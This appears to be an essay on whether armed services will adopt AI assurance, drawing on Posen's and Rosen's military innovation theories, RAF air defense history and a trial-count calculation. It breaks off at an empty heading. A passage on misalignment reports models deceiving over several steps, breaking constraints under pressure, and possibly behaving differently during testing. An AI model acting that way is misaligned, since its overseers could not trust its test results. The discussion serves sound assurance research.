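# Military innovation theories and whether armed services will adopt AI assurance practices

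## What it would mean for a service to adopt AI assurance

Scholars of military innovation, a field on the border of political science and history, try to explain why armed services change the way they fight, and why they often fail to. Armed services are the armies, navies, air forces, marine corps and space forces that recruit, train, equip and promote their own people. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, divides the research into four schools, following an earlier survey by Adam Grissom. Barry Posen and his successors attribute change to civilians outside the service and the mavericks they find inside it. Andrew Bacevich and others attribute it to rivalry between services, Stephen Rosen to contests between the branches of a single service, and Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff to culture. Grissom complained that all four schools concentrated on change from the top down, and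 much of the research since then has been about soldiers who improvise in the field.

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence, before and during an AI system's use, that it will do what its users need and nothing harmful that they did not ask for. Armed services already make heavy use of AI that needs assurance. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026.

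Military innovation theories were not built to explain whether a service would make assurance part of how it fights, or what could bring that about. Their standard cases are new ways of winning, such as the aircraft carrier. In Rosen's account, a successful reformer offers colleagues a new "theory of victory", an explanation, accepted inside the service, of how a new way of fighting would win a future war. An officer who argues for assurance has something less attractive to offer. Testers find faults and sometimes delay a weapon that other officers want now. When they succeed, they prevent accidents, which is hard to document in a case for promotion.

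Civilians do not reliably take the testers' side either. The Department of War (2026), in the AI strategy that its Secretary signed in January, named test and evaluation among the areas where officials must "eliminate blockers" to rapid fielding. (Department of War is the current administration's name for the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon for short.)

### Who decides, and where doctrine comes in

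No single American office can decide that the armed forces will adopt assurance. A service buys systems, trains people to use them and writes its own manuals, but the combatant commands, such as Central Command, run wars with forces drawn from all the services. The Secretary's civilian offices sit above both and divide the testing of AI among themselves. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), each service's own test agency runs the operational trials, in which ordinary users work the system in realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves any departure from the manual for systems on an oversight list. The under secretary for research and engineering reviews the earlier, developmental tests of major programs.

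The Pentagon also has a central AI office under a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), this office writes the guidance on responsible AI, while the services and other components carry it out and find the staff for it.

Congress writes the statutes and approves the funding. Its role matters because the January strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. The board could therefore waive a testing rule set by the Secretary, but not one that Congress has written into law.

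Because of this division, a service could teach its people to be careful about AI and then lend them to a command that relies on a model the service never tested. In the January strategy, the Secretary at least recognized that both sides matter by telling every service chief and every combatant commander to name an AI Integration Lead.

Doctrine is a service's authoritative teaching on how its forces fight, expressed in manuals, training and exercises. Policy sets out what officials must do, such as which tests a program manager has to run before buying. Doctrine is less binding. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, joint doctrine has been officially described since 2019 as "official advice", with the commander's judgment "paramount in all situations". A colonel who departs from doctrine may have judged badly but has not broken a rule, unlike a program manager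 who skips a mandatory test. But doctrine reaches people whom testing policy does not. Lieutenants learn it at school and staffs rehearse it in exercises, and hardly any of them will read an acquisition manual. A service could therefore follow every testing policy and still teach its officers nothing about what to do when an AI system goes wrong during an operation.

### Whether assurance is a military innovation

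Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck surveyed dozens of earlier studies in a 2022 article and found little consensus on what a military innovation is. They defined it as "changes in the conduct of warfare" that are "designed to increase the ability of a military community to generate power", as quoted in Inkstick Media's *Unmaking Modern Strategy*. The community can be a whole force or a part of one, such as the US Marine Corps. According to *Defining Military Innovation*, a summary of the article, an innovation need not succeed, and it passes through three stages: invention, incubation and implementation. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier with HMS Furious in 1917. During incubation, between the wars, American naval aviators used exercises and war games to work out that a carrier could be a mobile airfield and not just a spotter for battleships. Implementation came in the Second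 World War. The innovation took more than a new kind of ship, so it helps to distinguish military innovation, a major change in how a service fights or organizes, from the purchase of new equipment.

Testing an AI system on a range before purchase is part of procurement and does not change how a service fights, so it does not count as a military innovation. Checking the system during operations can. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that for AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps using tools and memory, some of the evidence can only come from service use. The decision to field the system then becomes "a continuing act". This changes how a headquarters fights, because someone on the commander's staff has to watch for changes in the system's behavior, know when old test results no longer apply,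 and be ready to withdraw the system.

The other half of the definition concerns generating power, and here most officers would object that a test reduces power if it keeps a working system out of a war for six months. The Pentagon's reply, set out in its 2022 plan for responsible AI and repeated by GAO, is that well-founded trust speeds up adoption. Kane and Chaudhry make the same case from the operator's perspective, arguing that people in the field bypass systems they do not trust, so a rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose. This seems right, but it supports tests that finish on time and gives little help to a tester who wants another three months.

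On balance, assurance is not a military innovation in Horowitz and Pindyck's sense if it is only a check before purchase, but it could be one if it becomes a routine part of command. There is some precedent for applying the theories this broadly. Griffin cites work by Kjell Inge Bjerga and Torunn Laugen Haaland on joint doctrine in Norway, where the change had purposes other than operational effectiveness. This support is weak, though, because it comes from one small state and the classic cases all concern fighting power.

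### The parts of AI assurance

Engineers organize assurance as a case with three parts, which Richard and colleagues set out: claims about what must hold for the system to be acceptable, evidence from what testers have observed, and an argument for why evidence gathered in one setting supports a claim about another. For a system that picks out missile launchers in drone video, the claim might be that it finds nine launchers in ten, in desert terrain and under jamming. The evidence is a set of trial results from a range in Nevada. The argument has to give good reasons to expect similar performance wherever the next war is fought.

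People tend to skip that last part, and Richard and colleagues think it is where assurance for AI agents is weakest. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions that the practices rest on, and concluded that agents weaken all eight. They also distinguish testing, evaluation and the determination to field, which are often conflated in everyday speech. Testing produces data, and evaluation means judging that data against criteria. The official who decides whether to field the system weighs that judgment against operational need, cost and schedule. That official is usually outside the test organization, so a tester can do everything properly and still be overruled.

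As for what the evidence should be about, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, names four properties and defines each of them:

- Reliability is "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- Robustness is the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", and these include circumstances "outside intended operating conditions".
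- Steerability means being able to "shape the internal behavior of a system to pursue a given set of objectives".
- Controllability means being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed".

Whether a system is reliable depends on the "given conditions." A drone that navigates perfectly until someone jams its satellite signal is reliable under the conditions its makers had in mind, but it is not robust. Steerability concerns which objectives the system pursues. Controllability concerns the humans as much as the machine, since monitoring is only useful to people with the time and authority to act on it.

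### Unreliable systems and misaligned ones

An unreliable system fails at the task its users gave it. For example, an intelligence officer might ask a language model about an air-defense battery that does not exist, and the model might supply a location and a unit number. The answer is fluent but wrong, and the model has no aim of its own in giving it. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models gave invented answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, and to as many as 94 percent of questions about things that do not exist. They warn that a staff officer is inclined to defer to an articulate recommendation with precise coordinates. That danger remains, although models have improved quickly since the benchmark and its exact rates are probably out of date.

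An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims other than those its developers and users intend, possibly while appearing to comply. Richard and colleagues offer an invented scenario in which an AI system reorders priorities across several levels of command as a battle develops. The system might be responding to new intelligence, as the commander wants, or it might have misread the commander's intent and be working efficiently toward the wrong end. The order looks the same in both cases, and subordinate units start acting on it.

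The two faults can be hard to tell apart, since a single misreading might count as an ordinary error, but they call for different evidence. Testers can catch an invented air-defense battery by comparing answers with the truth and counting the misses. Counting does not help with the reordered priorities because each order is plausible on its own, so testers need to know what the system was trying to achieve. Richard and colleagues report that testers still have no agreed criterion for telling sensible adaptation from a drifting goal. They also cite benchmark results in which many leading models, put under pressure, broke their constraints or deceived over several steps, and newer generations were not reliably better. If a system can also behave differently during testing, even a long clean record is weaker evidence than it seems.

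### Five degrees of adoption

"Adopting assurance" could mean anything from a speech to a reorganized officer corps. Five degrees are visible from outside.

1. A policy statement. Leaders declare that AI must be reliable, or safe, or responsible. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the June 2026 memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars. Statements are cheap and easy to reverse: the same memorandum rescinded the previous administration's equivalent. Nor does every service statement on AI put its weight on assurance. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink told leaders to "dismantle barriers".

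2. A binding requirement. Program managers must test in a stated way, and somebody can hold them to it.

3. A staffed office able to refuse approval. Engineers call this a technical authority, an office independent of program managers that can decline to certify a system as safe or fit for use. It needs both the people and the veto.

4. A career field. Officers can specialize in assurance and still rise, through a promotion pathway, meaning a sequence of posts that leads to senior rank.

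5. Teaching in doctrine and exercises. Manuals cover what evidence stands behind a system and when that evidence lapses, and exercises include AI that fails, so that staffs practice noticing.

A service can skip steps, which are ordered roughly by how long they would take to undo, from those a new Secretary could reverse in an afternoon to those that would take a decade.

The second degree is easy to misjudge because much of what looks like a rule is advice. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, explains that instructions and manuals cover what testers must do, while guidebooks cover how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) therefore falls short of this degree. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), an analysis of the Pentagon's rules for buying software,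 similarly finds that the binding instructions require a test strategy, but that the AI-specific parts, such as which metrics to use, come from supplementary guidance.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* is binding. It implements *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's general instruction on operational testing, and requires test agencies to evaluate AI both as a component and as part of the whole system, with its human operators. As issued in December 2024, however, the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. Generative AI includes the language model Central Command used for targeting.

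On the third degree, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Filling the other seven would be only half of what is needed, because the duties officials described to GAO were assessment, testing, monitoring and streamlining policy, which do not include a right to say no. Kane and Chaudhry similarly complain that the White House ordered assurance in the June memorandum without naming an office responsible for it, although it did give several agencies the job of writing methods.

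People also mistake a designated post for a career field. Components have named leads for responsible AI, and service chiefs have integration leads, but an officer can hold such a post for two years and leave with nothing to show a promotion board. Exercises need the same scrutiny. Under the January strategy, an exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI risks losing funding, but the rule does not reward exercises in which the AI breaks.

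### How much testing a claim of reliability takes

A simple calculation shows what the second and third degrees would require of a service. Suppose a test agency wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. That standard is not extravagant, because at exactly one failure in 1,000, a targeting aid producing 1,000 targets a day would still get about one wrong every day.

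The simplest way to show it is a run of trials without a single failure. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of getting through one trial cleanly would be 0.999, and the chance of getting through n independent trials would be 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. The agency needs a run so long that a system this bad would survive it no more than 5 percent of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

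Rounded up, that is 2,995 trials. This is consistent with the less precise estimate in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases for statistical confidence. The January strategy calls for new models to reach users within 30 days of public release. Completing 2,995 trials in that time would require about 100 a day, including weekends, with no time set aside to plan the trials or read the results.

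The number of trials needed depends heavily on the reliability standard. Showing fewer than one failure in 100 uses takes 299 trials, or about ten a day for a month, which a determined test unit could manage. Showing fewer than one in 10,000 takes nearly 30,000 trials, or about 1,000 a day for a month. Live trials with real operators aren't feasible at that rate, so the agency has to rely on simulation, which is fast but requires the agency to show that the simulator resembles war.

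A run of 2,995 trials is enough only if the system never fails. An agency that allows for one failure needs about 4,740 trials for the same confidence. Even a system that fails once in 2,000 uses, half the failure rate the standard allows, has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Program managers can fairly object that such a test would reject many sound systems, and fixing that requires more trials.

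When the vendor replaces the model, the count of trials goes back to zero. The 2,995 trials measured the old model's failure rate, and the new model's may be better or worse. An agency could reasonably carry over some credit from the earlier results if it can show that the change was small in the ways that matter. That is very hard to show with a language model, since a newly trained version can improve on most tasks and get worse at one. Kane and Chaudhry say that constantly changing models have made "test now, deploy forever" obsolete. On a 30-day release cycle, a service would again have to run about a hundred trials a day for each new version.

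Worse, the system can change even when nobody has replaced any part of it. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea across changes of watch. It passes its observations and inferences to the next watch without marking which is which, and what it has stored affects what it does next. The software version hasn't changed since the test, so no rule calls for a retest, even though the agent is no longer the system the testers measured. Wiping its memory would restore that system but erase the picture the agent is there to maintain.

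The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Running 30 scenarios a hundred times each gives 3,000 results, but if the system has a weakness that none of the 30 scenarios tests, repeating them will never reveal it. The problem is worse with agents, because each step depends on the one before and an early error carries through the whole run. When errors are correlated, the tester's calculated margin of uncertainty is too narrow.

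Finally, the result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. A system that always fails under jamming and never fails otherwise will pass 2,995 trials, or 30,000, on a range without jamming. If the enemy then jams one mission in ten, the system will fail one mission in ten, a hundred times the rate the agency believed it had ruled out. *DoD Manual 5000.101* partly addresses this problem for the systems it covers by having testers keep an independent set of test data that they never share with the developers, and include cases unlike those the model trained on. But the testers still have to think of jamming beforehand, and the enemy will look for conditions they left out.

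## Posen's argument that civilians must force change

Running thousands of trials costs a service money, delays weapons its officers want, and exposes its plans to outsiders. Political scientists who follow Barry Posen would therefore expect civilians to have to force a service to run them.

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen compared France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He asked whether each country's doctrine was offensive, defensive or deterrent, how well it fitted the government's political aims, and how innovative it was. He then tested two theories against these findings. Organization theory explains a service's behavior by the interests of large organizations, while balance of power theory explains it by threats from rival states. Posen found balance of power theory more useful overall, but his account of innovation needs both. Organization theory explains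 why services don't innovate on their own, and balance of power theory explains why civilians force them to.

### The premises

Posen starts from the claim that military services, like other large organizations, seek autonomy, resources and certainty. Services have unusually strong reasons to seek them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, lecture notes from the university where Posen teaches, points out that a combat officer has only one possible employer and usually cannot change countries, so the officer's fortunes depend on the service's. Certainty is scarce because most services go years without fighting and cannot rehearse a war realistically. Doctrine gives people an agreed way to act when war begins.

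In Posen's account, innovation threatens military services' interests by moving money away from established branches, devaluing what senior officers know, and giving civilians a reason to ask questions. War may also come while the force is half changed. According to the MIT notes, "an agreed poor doctrine may be preferable to none at all" for a force about to fight. Posen therefore expects services to rarely innovate unless they suffer a serious defeat or an outsider pushes them.

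Civilians usually leave military doctrine alone because it is technical and often secret. When a rival state grows more dangerous, they start to examine it, because a bad doctrine could mean losing the country. But they don't know enough to write a better one, so they look for what Posen calls mavericks, officers with unconventional ideas who will work with politicians against their superiors' wishes. The mavericks work out the details of the new doctrine with money and protection from the politicians.

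Posen also holds that services left to themselves prefer to attack, because the attacker chooses the time and place and can impose a plan on the enemy. This preference matters for the British case.

Germany seems to fit. In the account given by The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation*, Heinz Guderian and a minority of like-minded officers developed armored warfare against resistance inside the army, and Hitler, who meant to fight his continental neighbors, backed them. The same article credits the army's own chief, Hans von Seeckt, with secretly preserving a core of aviation officers after the Versailles treaty banned a German air force, and no civilian had to force him. In France the army kept a tightly controlled, defensive way of fighting and civilians mostly let it, which Posen treats as stagnation for want of intervention. (Elizabeth Kier disputes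 this, tracing the doctrine to domestic politics and army culture.)

### British air defense, 1934–40

Britain is a hard test for Posen's theory because the doctrine of the Royal Air Force (RAF) favored bombing over air defense. Its war manual called the bomb "the chief weapon of an air force", and its leaders held that the best protection against enemy bombers was to bomb the enemy harder. Overy, in *Doctrine Not Dogma*, links this doctrine to the RAF's weak position in Whitehall. The army and navy wanted the RAF's aircraft to support their own forces, and a doctrine that only an independent air force could carry out helped the RAF survive and get money from the Treasury. This behavior fits Posen's first premise well.

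In October 1933 Germany walked out of the disarmament conference at Geneva, and the British government set up a committee on rearmament. Two of its civilian members, Robert Vansittart of the Foreign Office and Warren Fisher of the Treasury, pressed for 25 more squadrons to strengthen the air defenses of the South East and the Midlands. The RAF's chief, Sir Edward Ellington, thought the fighter force adequate. In February 1934 he refused to enlarge the defense "at the expense of the offense" until the RAF had completed an older plan for 52 squadrons (quoted in Alexander, *‘Despised and Neglected’?*).

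Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, got the cabinet to overrule both the committee and the Air Ministry. He cut the cost of the rearmament program by 30 percent, halving the army's funding, reducing the navy's by 60 percent and almost doubling the RAF's. The new plan, Scheme A, provided for the RAF's home force to grow from 28 bomber squadrons to 41 and from 13 fighter squadrons to 28 by 1940.

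More fighters would not help if they took off too late. Observers telephoned a warning when bombers crossed the coast, and fighters then took off and climbed to 14,000 feet to meet them. To allow for the climb, the planners of 1923 had left 35 miles between the coast and the zone where the fighters would engage. A bomber crosses 35 miles in 21 minutes at 100 miles an hour, but in ten and a half at 200. As bombers got faster, the defenders had to detect them out at sea. The RAF's acoustic mirrors, which were sound detectors 200 feet long, had only limited success in the 1933 exercise.

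A committee of scientists under Henry Tizard, rector of Imperial College London, first met on January 28, 1935. On February 21 it considered a paper by Robert Watson-Watt that proposed detecting aircraft by radio. The first demonstration of radar followed at Daventry five days later. Hugh Dowding, who had joined the RAF's top leadership in 1930 with responsibility for supply and research, took over the new Fighter Command in July 1936. He built radar into a network of observers, telephone lines and operations rooms that could direct fighters onto each raid.

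The other civilian intervention in Posen's account is the review by Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the coordination of defence. Peden describes the review in *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities*. The cost of rearmament had alarmed the Treasury, and in mid-1937 Inskip began looking for ways to keep five years of spending within what the country could afford. Each chief of staff gave evidence for his own service, in effect competing with the others. In December, Inskip's report ranked defense against air attack and the protection of trade routes first, then overseas territories, and help for European allies last.

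Inskip gave priority to the RAF's fighters and put off its heavy bombers. According to The Strategy Bridge, he decided to buy more fighters than the RAF had asked for because he reasoned that Britain had to survive a knock-out blow in the first weeks and could then wear Germany down through its command of the sea. Fighters were also cheaper. The planned size of the force hardly changed. Air of Authority, a reference site on RAF history, lists 2,387 front-line aircraft at home in the October 1937 plan and 2,305 in the January 1938 plan that replaced it. After the Munich crisis in September 1938, the government decided to expand Fighter Command to 50 squadrons. In the summer of 1940, those squadrons denied the Luftwaffe control of the air over the Channel, which made a German invasion untenable.

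### What the RAF had already built

Stephen Rosen reads the same history differently and argues that air defense evolved from 1923 onward with the support of the RAF's own leaders. The historian John Ferris, quoted in Jordan's *The Air Defence of Great Britain*, goes further and judges that British air defense was already "the best on earth" by 1934, which was before Chamberlain's money had bought anything.

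The basic design dates from the First World War. On June 13, 1917, German Gotha bombers killed 162 people in London. The War Cabinet appointed a committee of two, the prime minister and General Jan Smuts, which took eight days to recommend putting the city's guns and fighters under a single commander. Major General E. B. Ashmore, an artilleryman and pilot, got the job. He placed a belt of guns 25 miles east of London with a fighter zone behind it, and improved the telephone lines between the observers and his operations center.

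RAF and army planners revived Ashmore's layout in 1922, when the government was worried about French bombers. The next year Sir Hugh Trenchard, the RAF's chief and its great advocate of bombing, proposed a force with three bomber squadrons for every fighter squadron. His four air vice marshals in Britain talked him down. He settled on 35 bomber and 17 fighter squadrons, almost exactly the average of what the four had suggested. The squadron numbers that Alexander gives allow a comparison over time:

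| Home air force | Bomber squadrons | Fighter squadrons | Bombers per fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan of 1922 | 14 | 9 | 1.6 |
| Trenchard's first proposal, 1923 | 39 | 13 | 3.0 |
| Plan adopted in 1923 | 35 | 17 | 2.1 |
| Actual force, early 1934 | 28 | 13 | 2.2 |
| Scheme A, 1934 | 41 | 28 | 1.5 |

By 1925 Britain had the only integrated air defense system in the world, and the RAF exercised it regularly. In the 1931 exercises, fighters intercepted 83 percent of the daylight raids on London and 46 percent of the night raids. Exercises overstate how well defenders would do in war, and these took place before bombers became much faster. But the RAF would hardly have exercised the system regularly if it had thought air defense pointless.

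The RAF's history weakens the premise that innovation threatens what a service wants. In the early 1920s ministers seriously considered abolishing the RAF, and Alexander argues that the 1923 decision to build a large home defense force secured the service's independence. Air defense brought the RAF autonomy and money, even if Trenchard would have liked to spend more of that money on bombers.

The premise about mavericks has weaker support. Dowding had run the service's research for years, so he was not an outsider, although Mallinson, writing in the *Spectator*, describes him as one of the few senior officers whom the bomber doctrine failed to convince. Parts of his system were also older than his appointment. Jordan rejects the claim that mavericks and prescient civilians defeated a bomber-obsessed Air Staff. Inskip relied on a panel of senior civil servants. The evidence on radar is mixed.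 An Air Ministry official who reviewed the files in 1934 found that nobody had worked with scientists on early warning, yet Tizard had visited the air defense headquarters that October to discuss "electrical" methods. Civilians did need expertise, but they got much of it from officials and scientists.

Posen's defenders have good answers to Rosen. Cabinets ordered the air defense system of 1917 and the force of 1923, so the work inside the RAF that Rosen admires began with civilian decisions. The effort also varied with the threat, as balance of power theory implies. The RAF had no squadrons assigned to home air defense for three months in 1920, when no plausible enemy was in range, and development slowed again after the Locarno treaties of 1925 seemed to settle the borders of western Europe. In 1934, the head of the RAF was on record as opposing more fighters.

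Civilians seem to deserve credit for deciding how much air defense Britain would have, and airmen for working out most of how to provide it. Left alone, the RAF would probably have kept refining a system with 17 fighter squadrons. Without the RAF's experience, Chamberlain's money would have bought fighters that nobody knew how to direct.

### Whether a service obeys

A service may not carry out an order from civilians as they intended. Inskip's top priority included anti-aircraft guns, which belonged to the army. The War Office cut its program to fit his financial limits, but Peden found that it cut the anti-aircraft units by more than the expeditionary force, whose role on the continent Inskip had ranked last. In March 1938 a Treasury official complained that the army's leaders were still "clinging" to a force fit for war on the continent. The generals had a point, so civilian intervention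 can be effective and still be wrong. When Germany attacked France in 1940, the British force there was still far from ready, and Alexander thinks a stronger one would have made the French defeat less likely.

Deborah Avant's *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994) examines this problem of control. Avant treats civilians as principals who must monitor and reward the service, their agent. The outcome depends on how many principals there are. A British cabinet with a majority in Parliament can act as a single principal, and officers who anticipate its wishes do well. In the United States, the president and Congress share control of the services' money and senior appointments, and when they disagree, a service can turn to whichever is more sympathetic to resist the other. Avant compared the British Army, which adapted to guerrilla enemies in the Boer War and in Malaya, with the US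 Army in Vietnam, which largely kept to conventional methods even though President Kennedy had pressed it to prepare for counterinsurgency.

If Avant is right, a determined president can intervene and fail, and a service can change without visible intervention because its officers see what civilian leaders want. A defender of Posen could answer that Vietnam never threatened the survival of the United States, so civilians had no reason to press as hard as Chamberlain did. That is a fair point about Vietnam, but it does not explain Malaya, where the guerrilla war did not threaten Britain's survival either. Divided civilian control makes evasion easier, but Avant's account has trouble explaining why the War Office evaded civilian direction in 1938, when it answered to a single cabinet.

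### A change no civilian ordered

The US Air Force's adoption of Battlefield Air Interdiction, air attack on enemy ground forces that will soon reach the front, is harder to explain with Posen's theory. In the 1970s and early 1980s, American planners expected the Soviet army to attack in successive waves, and US Army officers concluded that they could not hold the first wave unless somebody delayed the later ones. The Army built this idea into AirLand Battle, the doctrine it published in 1982, which depended on Air Force aircraft. The Air Force was used to choosing its own targets beyond the front line, but it agreed to let the ground commander's needs influence the choice and spent heavily on sensors and weapons for the task.

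This happened in peacetime without civilian orders, and the Air Force lost some autonomy as a result. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes say that innovations straddling the boundary between services should face "extremely hard going". General William DePuy, who wrote the Army's previous doctrine, had decided that changing the Army was hard enough. He more or less made a private agreement with the Air Force that left it everything beyond a certain line on the map.

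Two pressures seem to have overcome the obstacles. Officers in both services recognized the Soviet threat without politicians pointing it out. They also faced critics at home, including a reform caucus in Congress that attacked expensive weapons and outdated doctrine. A shared plan for a war in Europe made their budgets easier to defend.

The better defense of Posen's theory here is that the change was shallow. According to the MIT notes, the "air" part of AirLand Battle still looked underdeveloped in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army kept working on long-range rockets to do what the Air Force "never quite offered". If so, Battlefield Air Interdiction is a partial exception to a theory that holds as a tendency. A weaker defense is to count the congressional critics, and the Pentagon civilians who were promoting deep-strike technology at the time, as intervention. Some civilian in Washington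 is always criticizing the services, so by that standard almost any American innovation would confirm the theory.

Evidence from the Army alone also suggests that military resistance to change is only a tendency. In *Defense Policy and Doctrinal Insulation*, Miller (2005) counted at least a dozen changes in US Army doctrine over the twentieth century, many of them innovative. Foreign threats explained much of this, particularly in the first half of the Cold War. Later, the Army used new doctrine to insulate itself from the shifting policies of its civilian leaders. Because a new manual can serve to limit civilian influence, its publication does not prove that civilians got what they wanted.

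### Orders for speed and orders for testing

Posen's premises imply that a service left to itself will do little to assure its AI systems. An office that can refuse to approve a system takes autonomy from the officers who want that system, and trials cost money. The desire for certainty could encourage or discourage testing. Commanders who hate surprises have reason to want proof that a targeting aid still works under jamming. But if the war plan already depends on the aid, a bad test result is an unwelcome surprise too, and Posen would expect most officers to protect the plan.

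A rising threat would lead civilians to intervene, but they would order whatever they thought the threat required. British ministers drew different conclusions from the same German air force. In 1934 they sought parity in the air and planned for more bombers than fighters. In 1937 Inskip put fighters first, largely because parity had become unaffordable. A government that fears a rival's military AI can just as easily order the services to move faster, as the Pentagon did in January 2026 when it listed testing among the areas to clear of "blockers". A government would order more testing if it thought unreliable AI could lose a war, perhaps because an enemy had learned to deceive the systems or one of them had killed the wrong people.

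Those civilians would also need someone to tell them which assurance practices to ask for. This might be a maverick, such as a test officer with records of failed trials and access to a congressional committee, though the British experience suggests that scientists and career officials could also fill the role. In the United States, if Avant is right, the president and Congress would also have to agree on the order, since a service that disliked it could otherwise wait for one of them to give way.

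The best evidence for Posen's argument would be a service that began holding back systems because of test results only after civilians ordered it to, over its chief's recorded objections. That evidence would be stronger if the effort faded once the civilians lost interest. Evidence against the argument would include a service that funded its own assurance specialists and gave them a veto before any civilian asked, or one that did not change its practices after civilians facing an acute threat ordered rigorous testing.

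Announcements are poor evidence either way, because the War Office accepted Inskip's limits and then set its own priorities. Comparing the posts filled, trials run and systems delayed before and after an order would be more informative. But officers who see an order coming may act first and appear to have acted freely. To tell the difference, a researcher would need the service's internal papers from the months before the change, which may stay classified for decades.

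## Rosen's argument that services change through officers' careers

Rosen argued in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that a service can transform itself in peacetime if its senior officers change who gets promoted. He drew on 21 cases, most of them American or British. Posen, by contrast, expected a service left to itself to protect its established branches.

Civilians can order a service to fight differently, but they don't control the promotions that decide who will command it in 15 years. Avant blamed the US Army's neglect of counterinsurgency in Vietnam on divided civilian control, while Rosen blames the Army's career incentives. Advising foreign troops did little for an officer's prospects, so ambitious officers had little reason to take it up, despite President Kennedy's orders. Rosen also doubts that mavericks help. Billy Mitchell, the Army aviator who campaigned publicly for air power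 in the 1920s, drew attention to the issue, but outsiders like him lack standing with their colleagues and often increase resistance to the changes they want.

In Rosen's account, peacetime change starts with respected senior officers who notice a shift in the security environment, meaning the economic, political and technological conditions that neither side controls. They do not need to know much about a particular enemy. American intelligence on the Japanese navy between the wars was poor, and the officers who developed carriers relied on simulated battles instead. From such simulations, the senior officers form a theory of victory, which they turn into everyday tasks by which the service can judge its officers. Then they create a promotion pathway for younger officers who are good at those tasks. The change is complete when those younger officers command the service, so it takes about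 as long as their rise to command.

Rosen uses "innovation" to mean a change in how a main combat arm fights or the creation of a new one. By this standard, the US Marine Corps innovated when it turned from small wars to landing on defended beaches. He calls better performance of a mission the service already accepts "reform", which would include infantry learning better discipline in the jungle.

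### How American aviators came to command the fleet

In March 1921 Captain William Moffett, who had just commanded the battleship *Mississippi*, took charge of US naval aviation. Navy pilots were unhappy with their career prospects and lack of command. That July Congress created a Bureau of Aeronautics, and Moffett became its first chief. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles 2011) describes the bureau as a powerful office that set the requirements for new aircraft, drew up the aviation budget and controlled aviators' training and, to some degree, their promotion. But Moffett could only recommend their assignments to the Bureau of Navigation, which managed the Navy's officers.

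The 1921 law required the bureau's chief and at least 70 percent of its officers to be pilots or "observers". Moffett was 52 and not a pilot. In March 1922 his bureau defined what a naval aviation observer had to know and proposed a course of study. Moffett took the course and qualified in June. The qualification let established battleship officers join aviation in mid-career, so the pilots had senior allies long before they were old enough to be admirals themselves.

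Meanwhile, officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, were playing war games with carriers the Navy did not yet have. Its only carrier was the *Langley*, a converted coal ship. In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) argues that these games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution, because players could try out strategies and types of ship that could not be tested in full-scale exercises. The fleet often used results from Newport as hypotheses to test in its annual exercises, the "fleet problems". A panel of senior officers called the General Board then questioned experts in secret hearings about whether a proposed ship design met a military need.

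The games suggested that a carrier's value depended on how many aircraft it could get into the air together. Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at the college, took command of the Battle Fleet's aircraft in 1925 and drilled the *Langley*'s crews in fast launches and landings. One day in August 1926, a single squadron made 127 landings. The practice helped when the ship later ran into heavy mist and the same squadron landed 12 planes in 21 minutes. These drills are what Rosen means by a task that embodies a theory of victory. They were repetitive, and a commander could see at once who was good at them.

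The *Langley* only scouted in the fleet problem of March 1925, but the fleet's commander, Admiral Robert Coontz, still urged the Navy to hurry to complete the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, two large carriers it was building on the hulls of unfinished battle cruisers. In January 1929 the two ships were on opposing sides in a fleet problem. The *Saratoga* left the main force with one cruiser as escort, circled to the south and launched 69 aircraft in the dark. They reached the Panama Canal undetected shortly after dawn and, for the purposes of the exercise, destroyed two sets of locks. A unit built around a carrier first appeared in the fleet's organization in the 1930 maneuvers.

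By then, aviators had a path to the Navy's top ranks. A law of June 24, 1926, reserved the command of carriers and seaplane tenders for pilots and observers, and the command of air stations, flying schools and flying units for pilots. Every carrier the Navy built would give an aviation officer a major command at sea. Marc Mitscher's career shows how long that path took. As a commander, he made the first landing on the *Saratoga* in January 1928. In early 1944, 23 years after Moffett took charge, he was a vice admiral leading Task Force 58, the massed carrier force that led the American offensive across the central Pacific.

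### Army helicopters and British carriers

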